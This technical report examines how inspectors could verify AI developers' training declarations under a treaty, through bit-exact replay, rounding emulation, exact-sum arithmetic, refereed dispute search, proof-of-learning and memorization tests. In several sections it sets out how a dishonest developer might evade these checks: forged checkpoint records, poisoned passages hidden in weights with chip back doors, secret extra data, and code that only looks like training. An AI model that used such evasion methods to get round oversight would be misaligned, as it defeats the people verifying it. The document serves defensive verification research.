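The most direct solution is a replay facility that holds a small cluster of every chip model developers declare. Nvidia guarantees bit-for-bit identical results only on chips of the same architecture with the same number of processor blocks, and not across versions of its software toolkit, according to documentation cited in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). The facility would therefore also need an archive of old software.

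Tests on finished models suggest that the particular card doesn't affect the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports identical results from the same models on Nvidia A100 chips rented from two cloud companies, one using plug-in cards and the other server modules. Updating the toolkit from version 12.8 to 12.9 also changed nothing, but the model's internal values shifted by 1 to 5 percent between versions 11.8 and 12.1.

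In the hypothetical run, 1,000 matched chips amount to 1 percent of the developer's cluster. If the treaty covered six chip models and developers did equally large runs on each, the facility would need 6,000 chips. Many would sit idle between inspections, and inspectors who wanted to reopen an old record would need chips that are no longer sold. A treaty could require each developer to set aside 1 percent of every cluster it builds, so that the developer bears the cost and the stock stays current. Putting the facility in the developer's own country would avoid much of the export problem, because the chips would never cross a border.

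The inspector would then be relying on chips that the other side had supplied. It could pick them at random from the developer's working cluster so that the developer couldn't prepare a special batch, but that would not help if the chipmaker had put the same back door in every chip.

Export controls also give some developers a reason to lie about their chips. A developer whose chips reached it illegally might declare a different chip model, and an exact replay would then fail even if the training had followed the rules. Governments would have to decide in advance whether inspectors may share what they learn about chips with the officials who enforce export law, because an honest declaration could expose the developer to penalties unrelated to the treaty.

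### Untrusted chips and a small trusted device

An inspector could also use chips it doesn't trust, as long as they never receive the answer it is checking. In Cankaya's system overview, fast commercial chips do the heavy calculation under instructions from a small, simple device that the inspector trusts. To check a training segment, the device would send the chips the starting checkpoint, the batches and the code, but not the declared end state. It would then hash their result and compare the hash with the developer's commitment.

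The trusted device would need only to check signatures, move data, compute hashes and compare bits, so a country could build it from simple parts. A related design, TrustGuard, which Cankaya cites, uses a small checker to redo a processor's arithmetic before any output can leave the machine. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype whose checker took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

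Hashing a large model would still be a lot of work for a small device. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for settling disputes about outsourced training, reports that hashing the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion weights took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. At that speed, hashing the 12 TB state in the invented run would take about half an hour, longer than the 17 minutes it takes to replay a step. Several devices could share the job by each hashing part of a Merkle tree.

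According to Cankaya, chips that aren't given the answer can pass only by computing correctly. That seems too strong for a chip with a back door, because the developer supplies everything the chip receives. Suppose the developer secretly added one poisoned passage to a batch. The passage would take up about 12 kilobytes, a billionth of the checkpoint, and the developer could hide it in the last digits of some of the weights. A chip built to look for it there could add the passage to the batch and reproduce the false state that the developer declared.

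Such an attack requires a corrupt chipmaker as well as a dishonest developer, and the inspector has two reasonable defenses. It could repeat some replays on chips from a maker that the developer's government doesn't influence, if the two kinds of chip could be made to produce matching results. Or the trusted device could recompute a random sample of the individual operations reported by the chips.

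Cankaya's design runs each replay on three small clusters in the developer's data center, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and releases nothing unless all three agree. For the invented run, that could mean 3,000 replay chips instead of 1,000. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but nobody has built the three-cluster part or measured its cost.

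### Imitating the original chip's rounding

An inspector that knew exactly how the developer's chips round could reproduce their results on its own processors. Cankaya built an emulator that does this for several Nvidia chips. On an A100, for example, a tensor core multiplies eight pairs of numbers, lines up the products in a window of 26 binary digits, cuts off whatever falls outside the window and adds the rest to a running total. The emulator cuts the products off at the same point. Nvidia chips look up exponentials in built-in tables that are slightly inaccurate, so Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through a real chip and stored the answers.

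The emulator matched every value it was tested on, including all 71 million intermediate values in one attention block of a model with 4 billion weights. It also reproduced the model's other main type of block on four Nvidia chip models. The inspector would need only a few chips from the other side, to calibrate the emulator. The developer would not have to change its software, only log details such as library versions and batch sizes. The emulator would also expose a false declaration of chip type, because different chips leave different rounding patterns.

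All of this concerns inference. Cankaya did not emulate the backward pass or the adding of gradients across chips. Before anyone could emulate the backward pass, developers would have to replace any atomic additions in their software for it with the repeatable versions that exist. The emulator also covers only Nvidia chips, although other researchers have profiled AMD's matrix units in a similar way.

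Speed would be a bigger obstacle for training than for inference. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sampled conversations a day from a large model would take the raw power of about three server processors, then multiplies this by at least ten to allow for the emulation. One step of the invented run occupies 100,000 chips for ten seconds. If each chip ran at 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the step would take one such server processor about 280 days, or nearly eight years with the tenfold overhead. An inspector with 10,000 processors would need about three months to check 298 steps, which is too slow for routine checks but could be worthwhile for a few disputed steps.

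### Arithmetic that gives the same bits everywhere

The remaining option is for the developer to train with arithmetic that gives the same result on any supported chip. An early attempt, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), has both sides calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the differences between their chips. Rounding fails to do this when a value falls near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. If one chip computes 0.12499 and another 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the inspector rounds them the same way.

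This worked on every pairing of three Nvidia chip models, for an image classifier and a language model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the inspector. The log for the language model took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the inspector needed only about 20 of the millions of entries. Each step covered 512 tokens, so at the same rate the log for a run on 400 billion tokens, like OPEN-1B's, would take up about 17 PB. A developer whose chips gave repeatable results could probably avoid storing most of this by regenerating the log for the segments that the inspector chose.

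A dishonest developer could also manipulate the log by choosing whichever rounding suits it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary backdoor, because few of the choices affect the inspector's result and all of them could occur in honest training on the declared data. They leave a full analysis to future work.

Arun and colleagues made every chip add numbers in the same order, an approach OPEN-1B later used. Their first version of Gensyn's RepOps library worked in 32-bit numbers on one Nvidia chip at a time. With it, training a model with 1 billion weights took 67 percent longer on an A100 and 374 percent longer on the older, smaller T4. A fixed order gives matching results only if the chips also round each operation identically. They generally do in 32-bit arithmetic, where makers follow a common standard, but not in the lower-precision formats that large runs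 now use.

CertiSum, the method from Rhyner and colleagues, gets around this by using exact sums. In its 4-bit format, every number is one of 15 simple values, such as 0.5, 3 or −6, multiplied by a power of two that a block of 32 numbers shares. In units of 0.5, the values are whole numbers no larger than 12, so the product of any two is a whole number no larger than 144. A 32-bit total stays exact up to 16,777,216, so if all the blocks use the same power of two, a chip can add more than 116,000 products without rounding.

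Blocks with different scales use up the available digits faster. CertiSum keeps simple statistics, such as the largest value in each row, and uses them to check whether a sum could need more digits than are available. If so, it recomputes the sum with more digits. In training on web text, 99.2 percent of the matrix results fit within the 24 available digits. For attention and most gradient calculations, CertiSum skips the check and goes straight to exact arithmetic. These calculations make up about half to two thirds of the matrix work.

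Rhyner and colleagues compared training on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, using the same 8-billion-weight model and 200 steps for which the makers' own software had given different results. On one chip and on four, the losses matched at every step and the hashes of the final weights and optimizer states were identical. This is the best evidence so far that two makers' chips can reproduce each other's training. These four-chip runs did not split any sum between chips, though. The test in which the layout changed every 40 steps did split sums, but it ran only on AMD hardware.

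The slowdown applies to the developer's whole run, not just the segments that an inspector picks. On larger inputs, the slowdown is 12 to 60 percent, which would add 1.4 to 7 days to the hypothetical run. On smaller inputs, it is 15 to 77 percent. Computer code takes 16 to 22 percent longer than web text because more of its sums fail the check. A developer moving from 16-bit training might not notice a slowdown, since CertiSum was at least as fast as 16-bit training on the larger inputs.

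By comparison, Nvidia's deterministic mode adds about 2 percent overhead, and a matched cluster takes another 1 percent of the developer's chips. Matched hardware is therefore the more efficient choice wherever both sides can get it and trust it. CertiSum has more overhead, but it would let each side run the check on chips it made itself. Each side could also write its own version of the software, because an exact sum has only one correct answer. With a fixed-order library, both versions would have to add the numbers in the same order.

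### Finding the first disagreement

When two exact replays disagree, somebody has to work out which is wrong. In a refereed comparison, two parties run the same job and a referee with very little computing power settles any dispute. Arun and colleagues designed Verde for a customer who hires two companies to train the same model, but the procedure would also suit an inspector and a developer who each replay segment 412 on their own chips:

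1. Both sides start from the committed checkpoint, hash the state after every step and give the hashes to the referee.
2. The referee looks for the first step at which the hashes differ. Suppose they agree after step 41,136 but not after step 41,137.
3. Each side lists every operation in that step, such as one matrix multiplication, with hashes of what went in and what came out. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
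4. If the two sides ran different operations, the referee consults the declared code. If they used different inputs, it asks for the chain of hashes that links the input to the agreed starting state or to an earlier operation. If the inputs match and the outputs don't, it recomputes that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that running the model takes, so each government could use a processor it made itself. The trainers would do more of the work, each re-running just under 6 percent of the training to search a whole run with 20 checkpoints at each level of detail, or about 1 percent with 100 checkpoints. Verde also at least doubles the total computation because two companies do the whole job, whereas a treaty inspector would duplicate only the sampled segments.

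Verde guarantees the right outcome if at least one party is honest. Rival governments are unlikely to conspire, but an honest inspector can still have a faulty chip. If the inspector's chip made an error at step 10 of a segment and the developer had cheated at step 50, they would first disagree at step 10, and the referee would rule against the inspector. The cheating would go unnoticed unless the inspector corrected the error and continued the replay. The treaty should therefore treat a ruling as settling only the disputed operation, not the whole segment.

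Refereed comparison depends on arithmetic that matches across the two sides' chips. Otherwise, the search would keep ending at a harmless rounding difference. Arun and colleagues needed RepOps for this reason, and CertiSum could make the method practical between chips from different makers.

### No published test on Huawei chips

| Method | Who pays most | Extra time | Chips tested | What ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
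| Matched chips | Whoever stocks the facility | 2% for Nvidia's deterministic mode | Nvidia A100 cards from two suppliers (Cankaya) | Inference |
| Blinded replay | Inspector | Not measured | None | Nothing yet |
| Emulation (Cankaya) | Inspector | At least 10 times, estimated | Nvidia A100, L40, L40S, H100 | Inference, 4 billion weights |
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | Both sides | 20–40% for the developer, 30–70% for the inspector | Nvidia A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | Training, up to 117 million weights |
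| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | Developer | 67–374% | Nvidia T4, A100 | Training, 1 billion weights |
| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | Developer | 12–60% on larger inputs | AMD MI350X, Nvidia GB200 | Training, 8 billion weights |

None of these tests included a Huawei or Google chip, and the OPEN-1B audit software from Donaghy and colleagues doesn't cover them either. The pairing that matters most for a treaty between the United States and China is therefore untested.

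Some of the methods would probably work poorly on other chips. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a study of matrix arithmetic on Huawei's older Ascend 910A, reports that the chip has no matrix units for 32-bit numbers, the format that the first version of RepOps relied on. Software would have to build 32-bit results from 16-bit operations, and matching an Nvidia chip bit for bit that way would be slow at best.

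Exact sums look more promising. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes a 4-bit format that suits Huawei's Ascend chips, which can multiply and add 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers in one operation. It also describes CertiSum's 4-bit format as a good fit for these chips. If a developer preferred Huawei's format, exact sums might still work, because its main scale is a small whole number times a power of two. Rhyner and colleagues say their approach could extend to an Nvidia format with that property, given new checks and new kernels. It is still unknown whether Ascend chips keep sums exact or round them at some step.

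Testing this would not require a treaty or a large cluster. Rhyner and colleagues compared one AMD chip with one Nvidia chip over 200 steps, and anyone with an Ascend chip and a working version of CertiSum could repeat the experiment. It would suit a joint project because neither government would have to reveal anything about its leading models. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American and Chinese researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

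## Telling a genuine training record from a forged one

If every sampled segment matches to the last bit, the inspector knows that the declared batches turn each segment's declared starting state into its declared end state. This doesn't prove that the developer produced the model that way, because the developer could have trained it on forbidden data and then built a lawful-looking record that ends in the same weights. In the simplest case, a record that starts from the finished model and lists no training steps would never fail a replay.

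Baker and colleagues call a declaration faithful if running the declared work gives the declared results, and unique if nobody could feasibly produce the declaration without doing that work. Replay tests only faithfulness, so the inspector needs other tests for uniqueness.

### Proof-of-learning and its security argument

Jia and colleagues made the first formal attempt at a record that only real training could produce. In their scheme, proof-of-learning, the developer logs the weights at regular intervals and, for every step, which data items were in the batch, a hash of those items, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log so that only the judge can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying the log and claiming to have published it first. The developer can keep its data private until the judge asks for particular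 batches, because the hashes prevent it from inventing batches afterwards.

The judge first checks the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, the judge runs a standard statistical test on each layer of whether its weights could have come from the declared random distribution. Weights stop passing this test soon after training starts. On two image classifiers, at least one layer failed after an average of seven training steps for one and a single step for the other, when the models were barely better than guessing. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own, and so on back to a random start.

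The judge then measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints. For each pass through the data, it re-runs the training steps behind the few largest moves and checks that the resulting weights are within a tolerance of the logged ones. Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who skips work usually has to make a large move somewhere.

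The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. For short segments, the gap between these two was large. On an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, the result of replaying one step differed from the logged result by about 0.1 percent of the distance between independently trained models. Repeating the whole run, with the same start and the same batches, produced a difference of about 96 percent of that distance. An honest repeat of the whole run would therefore be almost as far from the original as an independently trained model, so the judge has to check short segments.

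In their security argument, the forger is a thief who has the finished weights, the dataset and the settings, but not the random choices made during training. Rounding noise enters at every step, so the number of possible training paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the thief has practically no chance of reconstructing the original log. The thief could instead look for a different log that ends in the same weights, working backward from the finished model or forward from a random start.

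Working backward means solving for the weights before each training step. Jia and colleagues conjecture that this takes at least as much computation as the training step itself, because any numerical method has to compute at least one gradient to check its answer, but they knew of no way to prove it. When they worked backward for 50 steps, the weights they reached also failed the test for a random start.

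A forger who does a short genuine training run from random weights will not arrive at the stolen model, so the forged record needs a jump to reach it. In experiments, this jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models. Re-running the largest update in each pass through the data found the jump, whereas checking the same number of updates at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

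Later papers found that forging a record can take much less computation than assumed in this argument. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, says false proofs take little computation to generate and lists a more robust scheme as future work. Forgery is possible partly because many different checkpoints can lie within the allowed distance of a replayed result, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. A pass therefore shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible.

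Even a correct argument that forging a record costs more than training would not be enough for a treaty. Shavit points out that a developer hiding a forbidden run might be willing to spend more on a false record than the training cost.

### Testing what the model has just read

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder target, a training record that withstands any forger with a feasible amount of computation, even one who uses more than the training did. It assumes the inspector is allowed to see the data, weights and code.

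Their main tool is a side effect of training that, as far as they knew, nobody had documented. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training moves on. For a passage d and weights W, they define a memorization score:

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out passages) − (loss on d)

Suppose the average loss on held-out passages, which the developer kept out of training, is 3.00 at two neighboring checkpoints, while the loss on one training passage falls from 3.01 to 2.95. That passage's score, which is the held-out average minus its own loss, rises from −0.01 to 0.05. This suggests that the model trained on the passage between those checkpoints. The evidence from one passage is weak, but averaging over thousands can make it quite clear.

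Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the score for each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The pattern disappeared when they scored the checkpoints against a different data order. They found the same effect in three Pythia models, whose developers had published the exact data order. It was clearer in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. Near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, the effect weakened in the smaller model but remained visible in the larger one.

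Because a model temporarily memorizes some of the data it has just been trained on, an inspector can test a checkpoint without re-running any training. The inspector samples some of the data declared for a segment, computes the model's loss on it before and after that segment, and looks for a rise in memorization. In one simulated forgery, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 honestly up to the fifth checkpoint and invented the rest so that the loss curve stayed smooth. A test on 1 percent of the data exposed the invented checkpoints because they showed no recent memorization of their declared training text. In another simulated forgery, they joined the records of two different runs. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and memorization of all earlier segments disappeared there.

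Rounding should also have little effect on the test, since it compares average losses instead of individual weights, so an inspector could probably run it on chips from a different maker.

### Skipped data and extra data

A developer might train on only part of the data it declared, for instance to claim safety training that it didn't do. Choi and colleagues estimate an upper limit on the share that it skipped. They first find the change in score that the lowest 10 percent of held-out passages fall below. Passages that the model trained on should rarely fall below that line, but skipped passages behave like held-out ones, so about 10 percent of them will. If the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, then at least κ × 10 percent of the declared passages should be below the line, which gives

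κ ≤ (share of declared passages below the line) / 10%

If 3 percent of the sampled passages are below the line, the developer skipped at most about 30 percent of the passages. This limit holds only if the developer skipped passages at random, and a high limit doesn't prove that it skipped any. Choi and colleagues therefore use the result only to decide which segments to re-run. In trials with 0, 5, 50 and 95 percent of the data skipped, a 1 percent sample was enough to distinguish full training from training that skipped 5 percent.

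Secret extra data is harder to find because inspectors cannot test the model on passages they don't have. The memorization test did not detect the extra data even when one segment contained 50 percent more text than declared. But the weights moved further in that segment than in its neighbors, and they also did so when the researchers added only 5 percent more data of a different kind, from the code-sharing site GitHub. Re-running the segment then confirmed the mismatch. A developer could keep the movement normal by replacing some declared data with the hidden data, but the test for skipped passages might then detect the omission.

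If the developer adds data to every segment, the weights move further in all of them and no segment stands out. The protocol therefore always re-runs some randomly chosen segments to establish how far honest training moves the weights. A modest addition to a few segments can still pass all of these tests unless the random sample includes one of them.

### Starting weights and data order from a hash

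The memorization test shows that the model learned from the declared data in the declared order. A forger might still choose starting weights or data that lead to a model it already has. Choi and colleagues try to prevent this by taking both choices away from the developer. It has to compute a seed from the dataset itself:

seed = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data items, ‖ means joining end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document gives different starting weights and an unrelated order. The developer therefore cannot tailor a document to the weights that will be trained on it, because those weights can't be known until the whole dataset is fixed.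 The inspector needs only the hashes of the data to check the seed.

To check that the developer kept to this order, the inspector samples passages from a segment and counts how many gained more in score than the median training passage. If the declared order were wrong, about half would, and the chance of 70 or more out of 100 doing so would be about 1 in 25,000. The inspector can combine the counts from all the checkpoints, so it needs few passages from each.

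A forger could still try many seeds, hoping that one leads to the model it wants to disguise. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is hopeless. The units in a hidden layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, and a layer of 100 units has about 10^158 possible orders. Training from a random start is equally likely to end near any of these equivalent models, but the forger needs one in particular. The argument assumes that the equivalent models lie far apart, which is untrue for the simplest networks, and Choi and colleagues leave the exact conditions under which it holds to future work.

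They say their experiments cover all published attacks on proof-of-learning, but they did not run the attacks that use specially chosen starting weights or data, because they considered the seed rule a sufficient answer. They therefore have experimental evidence that their method works against invented checkpoints and joined runs, but only incomplete, theoretical evidence that it works against the other two attacks.

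### The combined protocol and its cost

Choi and colleagues combine the tests like this:

1. The inspector checks that the record ends in the model's actual weights.
2. It hashes the data and derives the seed, the data order and the held-out passages.
3. It checks that the starting weights follow from the seed, and rejects the record if they don't.
4. For every segment, it runs the tests for data order and skipped data. It also checks that the held-out loss changes smoothly and that the weights moved about as far as in neighboring segments. Any segment that fails goes on a list.
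5. It adds some randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. It re-runs every segment on the list and compares the results with the record.

The new tests take an estimated 1.3 percent of the compute used for training. In each segment, the inspector computes the loss on the equivalent of four samples, each 1 percent of the segment's size. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3 percent. The estimate excludes the compute needed to re-run segments.

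For the invented run, 1.3 percent of the work would occupy the inspector's 1,000 chips for about 15 days, compared with three and a half days for re-running 298 single steps. But the tests cover every segment, so they can find a single bad join that 298 random steps would probably miss. The sample could perhaps be smaller, since the memorization effect sometimes showed up with 0.1 percent of the data, which would cut the time to a day and a half. A larger run also shouldn't need a proportionally larger sample, because the precision of an average depends mainly on how many passages it includes.

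Moving the weights may be a bigger burden than the computation. The inspector needs the weights at every checkpoint, which for the invented run means loading 4 TB a thousand times. The developer would also have to expose far more of its model to the inspection equipment than if the inspector re-ran only a few dozen random segments.

Choi and colleagues call the protocol an opening proposal and say that it is not provably robust. It cannot detect small additions of data, such as copyrighted documents or planted backdoors, and it could miss small direct changes to the weights. A developer might hide larger changes by misreporting settings such as the learning rate, though nobody knew whether that would work without making the model worse. Forgeries that fail alone might succeed in combination. The protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer has to compute the seed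 before the data exists.

The experiments were also small and covered only language models. The largest model had 1 billion weights, a thousandth as many as the model in the invented run. The trend with size is encouraging, but it is based on only a few models.

### More constraints on the forger

Baker and colleagues generalize this approach by pairing replay with constraints, which are conditions that a genuine record meets easily and a forged one should not. Besides the tests of Choi and colleagues, they list constraints based on computing budgets, timing, hardware logs, known patterns in training and the structure of the code.

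| Constraint | What the inspector checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | The developer had too few spare chip-hours to make a forgery | Doesn't stop a cheap forgery |
| Timing | Results depend on a value that the inspector supplied during the run | Needs an outsider's input while the developer is training |
| More detail | Replay reproduces gradients, optimizer state and intermediate values as well as weights | Needs more storage and close numerical agreement |
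| Outside logs | The declared run reproduces values logged by chips or network taps | The hardware does not exist yet |
| Loss trends | Successive checkpoints improve at a rate that fits known scaling laws | The laws are imprecise and may not carry over to new designs |
| Varied gradients | Sampled gradients are not suspiciously alike | Aimed at an attack that is still hypothetical |
| Deliberate changes | Altering the data, weights or training method has the expected effect | Somebody has to know what to expect |

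The budget constraint brings the problem closer to the one Jia and colleagues tried to solve. If the inspector can account for nearly all of a developer's chips, it need only worry about forgeries that take less compute than the declared run. But later papers found such forgeries, so accounting for chips cannot replace the other constraints.

Time limits make it harder for the developer to construct a record backward from a finished model. If the inspector supplies a fresh random value for each segment and the developer has to commit to the segment's end state within 17 minutes, a forger would have to produce 1,000 plausible segments in a row, each within that limit. This may be the strongest constraint in the list, because it doesn't depend on any theory of how neural networks learn.

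Requiring a more detailed log also makes forgery harder. The original proof-of-learning log recorded the weights but not the optimizer state. If the log must also include AdamW's two running averages, a forger has to fake three consistent values for each weight instead of one, and the averages have to fit the gradients of the preceding steps.

Scaling laws are empirical formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computation grow. An inspector could use them to spot a model that is much better than its declared training could explain. But an honest developer who had found a more efficient method would look equally suspicious, so a mismatch is only a reason to look more closely.

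### Code that does not really train

All the tests so far assume the declared code is ordinary training code, but Baker and colleagues warn that it may not be. A program could look like a training step but overwrite the weights with numbers hidden in the data. Replay would reproduce the result exactly, because the inspector would be running the same program.

Their main remedy is to require the code to have the structure of gradient descent. The developer splits it into separate parts. One part runs the model and computes the loss, another computes the gradient, and a third updates the weights using only the current and earlier gradients:

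W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g(1), …, g(i))

Here g(i) is the gradient at step i and u is the update rule. The inspector connects the parts itself and isolates each one, so the update rule has no access to the training data. It can also limit the length of the update rule, for example to 10,000 characters of Python, which leaves little room for hidden weights. Plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam fit this form. AdamW does not, because it also shrinks the weights a little at each step, so the inspector would have to allow for that extra term. The inspector can test the gradient code by substituting its own version. The two versions may round differently, so this test would need a tolerance even if the main replay were exact.

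The remaining code runs the model and computes the loss. It has to be more flexible, so the inspector would concentrate on it, perhaps with the help of an AI model that reads code. A mathematical proof that the code behaves correctly would be stronger evidence, but would restrict how engineers could write it. Developers may also have to supply both the fast version they ran and a tidy version for the inspector to review, and the inspector would compare their outputs.

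Baker and colleagues argue that checking training code for hidden behavior is easier than checking software in general. A security reviewer has to consider every input a program might receive. An inspector only has to know whether the code misbehaved on the declared data, so hidden behavior that the run never triggered doesn't matter.

The data needs a similar review, because it could contain precomputed results or disguised material. The inspector could compare word frequencies with those expected for that kind of text, or measure how well an existing model predicts the text. It could also ask the developer to trace random samples back to a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated them. But somebody could have planted material in a public dataset, and a program that generates data may itself need checking. Unusual languages and new kinds of synthetic data would also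 cause false alarms.

### Why the right set of constraints is unknown

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which constraints will be sufficient to rule out forgeries. The main reason is that the constraints were designed against particular known attacks. To show that a set of constraints is sufficient, someone would have to prove that no feasible forgery method could satisfy them all, and the theory of how neural networks learn isn't good enough for that. Choi and colleagues accepted the same limit when they tested a list of forgeries instead of proving a result about all possible forgeries.

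The number of tests is also a poor guide to their combined strength. If ten tests each caught 90 percent of forgeries and worked independently, only one forgery in 10 billion would pass them all. But the tests are published, so a forger can design a record with all ten in mind. Several also rely on the same evidence, such as the loss at each checkpoint, so a method that defeats one may defeat others.

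Experiments could still show which constraints are weak, and *SciCheck* provides some evidence on statistical tests. Its first layer checks figures that the developer reports for every batch, including one that measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction. If a cheat flips the sign of a share s of the gradient values, this figure falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run. Flipping 30 percent leaves 16 percent of it, and the test caught every such run. Flipping 10 percent leaves 64 percent, and the test missed all of those runs on two kinds of model and most of them on the third, though replay caught them all.

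The same layer failed completely against invented stretches of training, because the cheat copied figures from its own honest training. Choi and colleagues' tests avoid this weakness because the inspector computes the losses from the committed weights and data. They would easily have caught this cheat, since copies of its last real checkpoint cannot show any new memorization of the data. Choi and colleagues did test a forger who hid the jump in the weights and kept the loss curve smooth, but that forger did not try to fake memorization. Neither paper tested a forger who tried to satisfy all the tests at once, so how well the constraints would work against one is still unknown.

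As described, *SciCheck* also does not require the committed segments to form one continuous run, so a developer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. The inspector should check that each segment starts from the exact state in which the previous one ended, and that the final state is the model under inspection. The inspector can do both by comparing hashes, without statistical tests.

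### What exact matching changes

If both sides use arithmetic that matches bit for bit, only one end state passes the check. When the check allows a tolerance, many end states pass, and a forger can look for a convenient one among them. Under exact matching, a forger who wants the record to end in a particular forbidden model would need declared data that leads to exactly those weights. That looks far harder, though this is a judgment rather than a proven result.

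Exact matching doesn't help with segments that nobody re-runs, or with code that only appears to train a model. An inspector would still need to review the code and test every segment, using little compute, to find joins in a spliced record. Donaghy and colleagues would rather have volunteers re-run every step of OPEN-1B. This would leave no joins unchecked, but re-running every step is impractical for the largest runs.

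OPEN-1B's data stream also lacks one of Choi and colleagues' protections. The order of its documents depends on a fixed seed and the names of the sources, but not on the text. A developer using the same design could edit a document without changing the order, and would therefore know in advance at which step each document would be used. Deriving the seed from a hash of the data would prevent this, and would require little more than hashing the dataset once before training.

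## Reinforcement learning and training with environments

Deriving the seed from a hash of the training data is impossible in reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training.

A training step begins with copies of the current model on many chips. Each copy gets a task, such as solving a math problem or fixing a bug, and works on it by generating text. If the task involves tools, some of that text is commands. The environment, the software around the model, runs the commands and returns the results, which the model reads before continuing. A rollout is the record of everything the model generated and received during one attempt. When the attempt ends, a program, another model or a person gives it a reward. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in well-rewarded rollouts more likely and sends the new weights to the copies for the next step.

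Rewards usually count relative to other attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. In its plainest form, the gradient for the update is the average over all generated tokens of

A × ∇ log π(token)

where A is the rollout's advantage and π(token) is the probability the model gave to that token after everything before it. Apart from the factor A, this is the same calculation as in ordinary training on text.

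Most of the computation in reinforcement learning usually goes into generating the attempts, or rollouts. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning run for a model with 32 billion weights in which contributors around the world generated rollouts on their own chips, which did most of the run's computing. Leading developers rarely publish how they divide computation between reinforcement learning and pretraining, so there is no reliable public figure for reinforcement learning's share of frontier training. A treaty could require developers to declare the split, since the two kinds of work need different records and checks.

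| Part of the step | What the developer records | What the inspector does | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Tokens, random seed, sampling settings, version of the weights | Scores the recorded tokens with those weights | Small deviations, if the chips differ |
| Environment | Every command and response, and the software used | Re-runs code and compares the rest with records | Web pages, outside models, people |
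| Reward | The score and whatever produced it | Runs the grader again | Human judgments, and whether the grader was any good |
| Update | The batch of rollouts and rewards, and the starting checkpoint | Replays it like any other training step | Whether the rollouts are genuine |

### Replaying the update

Once the rollouts are saved, the inspector can replay the update like any other training step. The replay requires every rollout in the batch, because the gradient sums contributions from all of them.

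Some training recipes also use the probabilities that the generating chips reported for their tokens. The trainer divides its own probability for a token by the reported one and weights the token by the ratio. If the trainer computes 0.4 and the generating chip reported 0.5, the token counts for 0.8 of its normal weight. A developer could misreport these probabilities to make some tokens count for more, so the inspector would have to recompute them. INTELLECT-2's trainer avoids the problem by computing the denominator itself, from the model's weights at the start of the step.

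A successful replay doesn't show that the model generated the rollouts. A developer could take text from somewhere else, give it a high reward, train on it and declare the run as reinforcement learning. The inspector therefore has to check where the rollouts came from.

### Scoring the recorded tokens

A model generates text one token at a time, but an inspector who already has the text can run it through the model in a single pass and see the model's predictions at every position. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built such a check in *DiFR* for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises.

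The check uses the way that programs choose tokens. The model gives each possible next token a score. The sampler adds random noise to every score, scaled by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. An inspector with the same seed can regenerate the same noise, so almost nothing is left to chance. The measure for each token is

δ = (highest total in the inspector's calculation) − (total of the recorded token)

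If the inspector's calculation picks the same token, δ is zero. Rounding differences between chips can produce a small δ even in an honest run. For example, two tokens might have totals of 7.31 and 7.29 on the developer's chips but 7.29 and 7.30 on the inspector's, which gives the recorded token a δ of 0.01. A token that somebody inserted by hand might have a δ of 5. The inspector caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the average with what honest runs produce.

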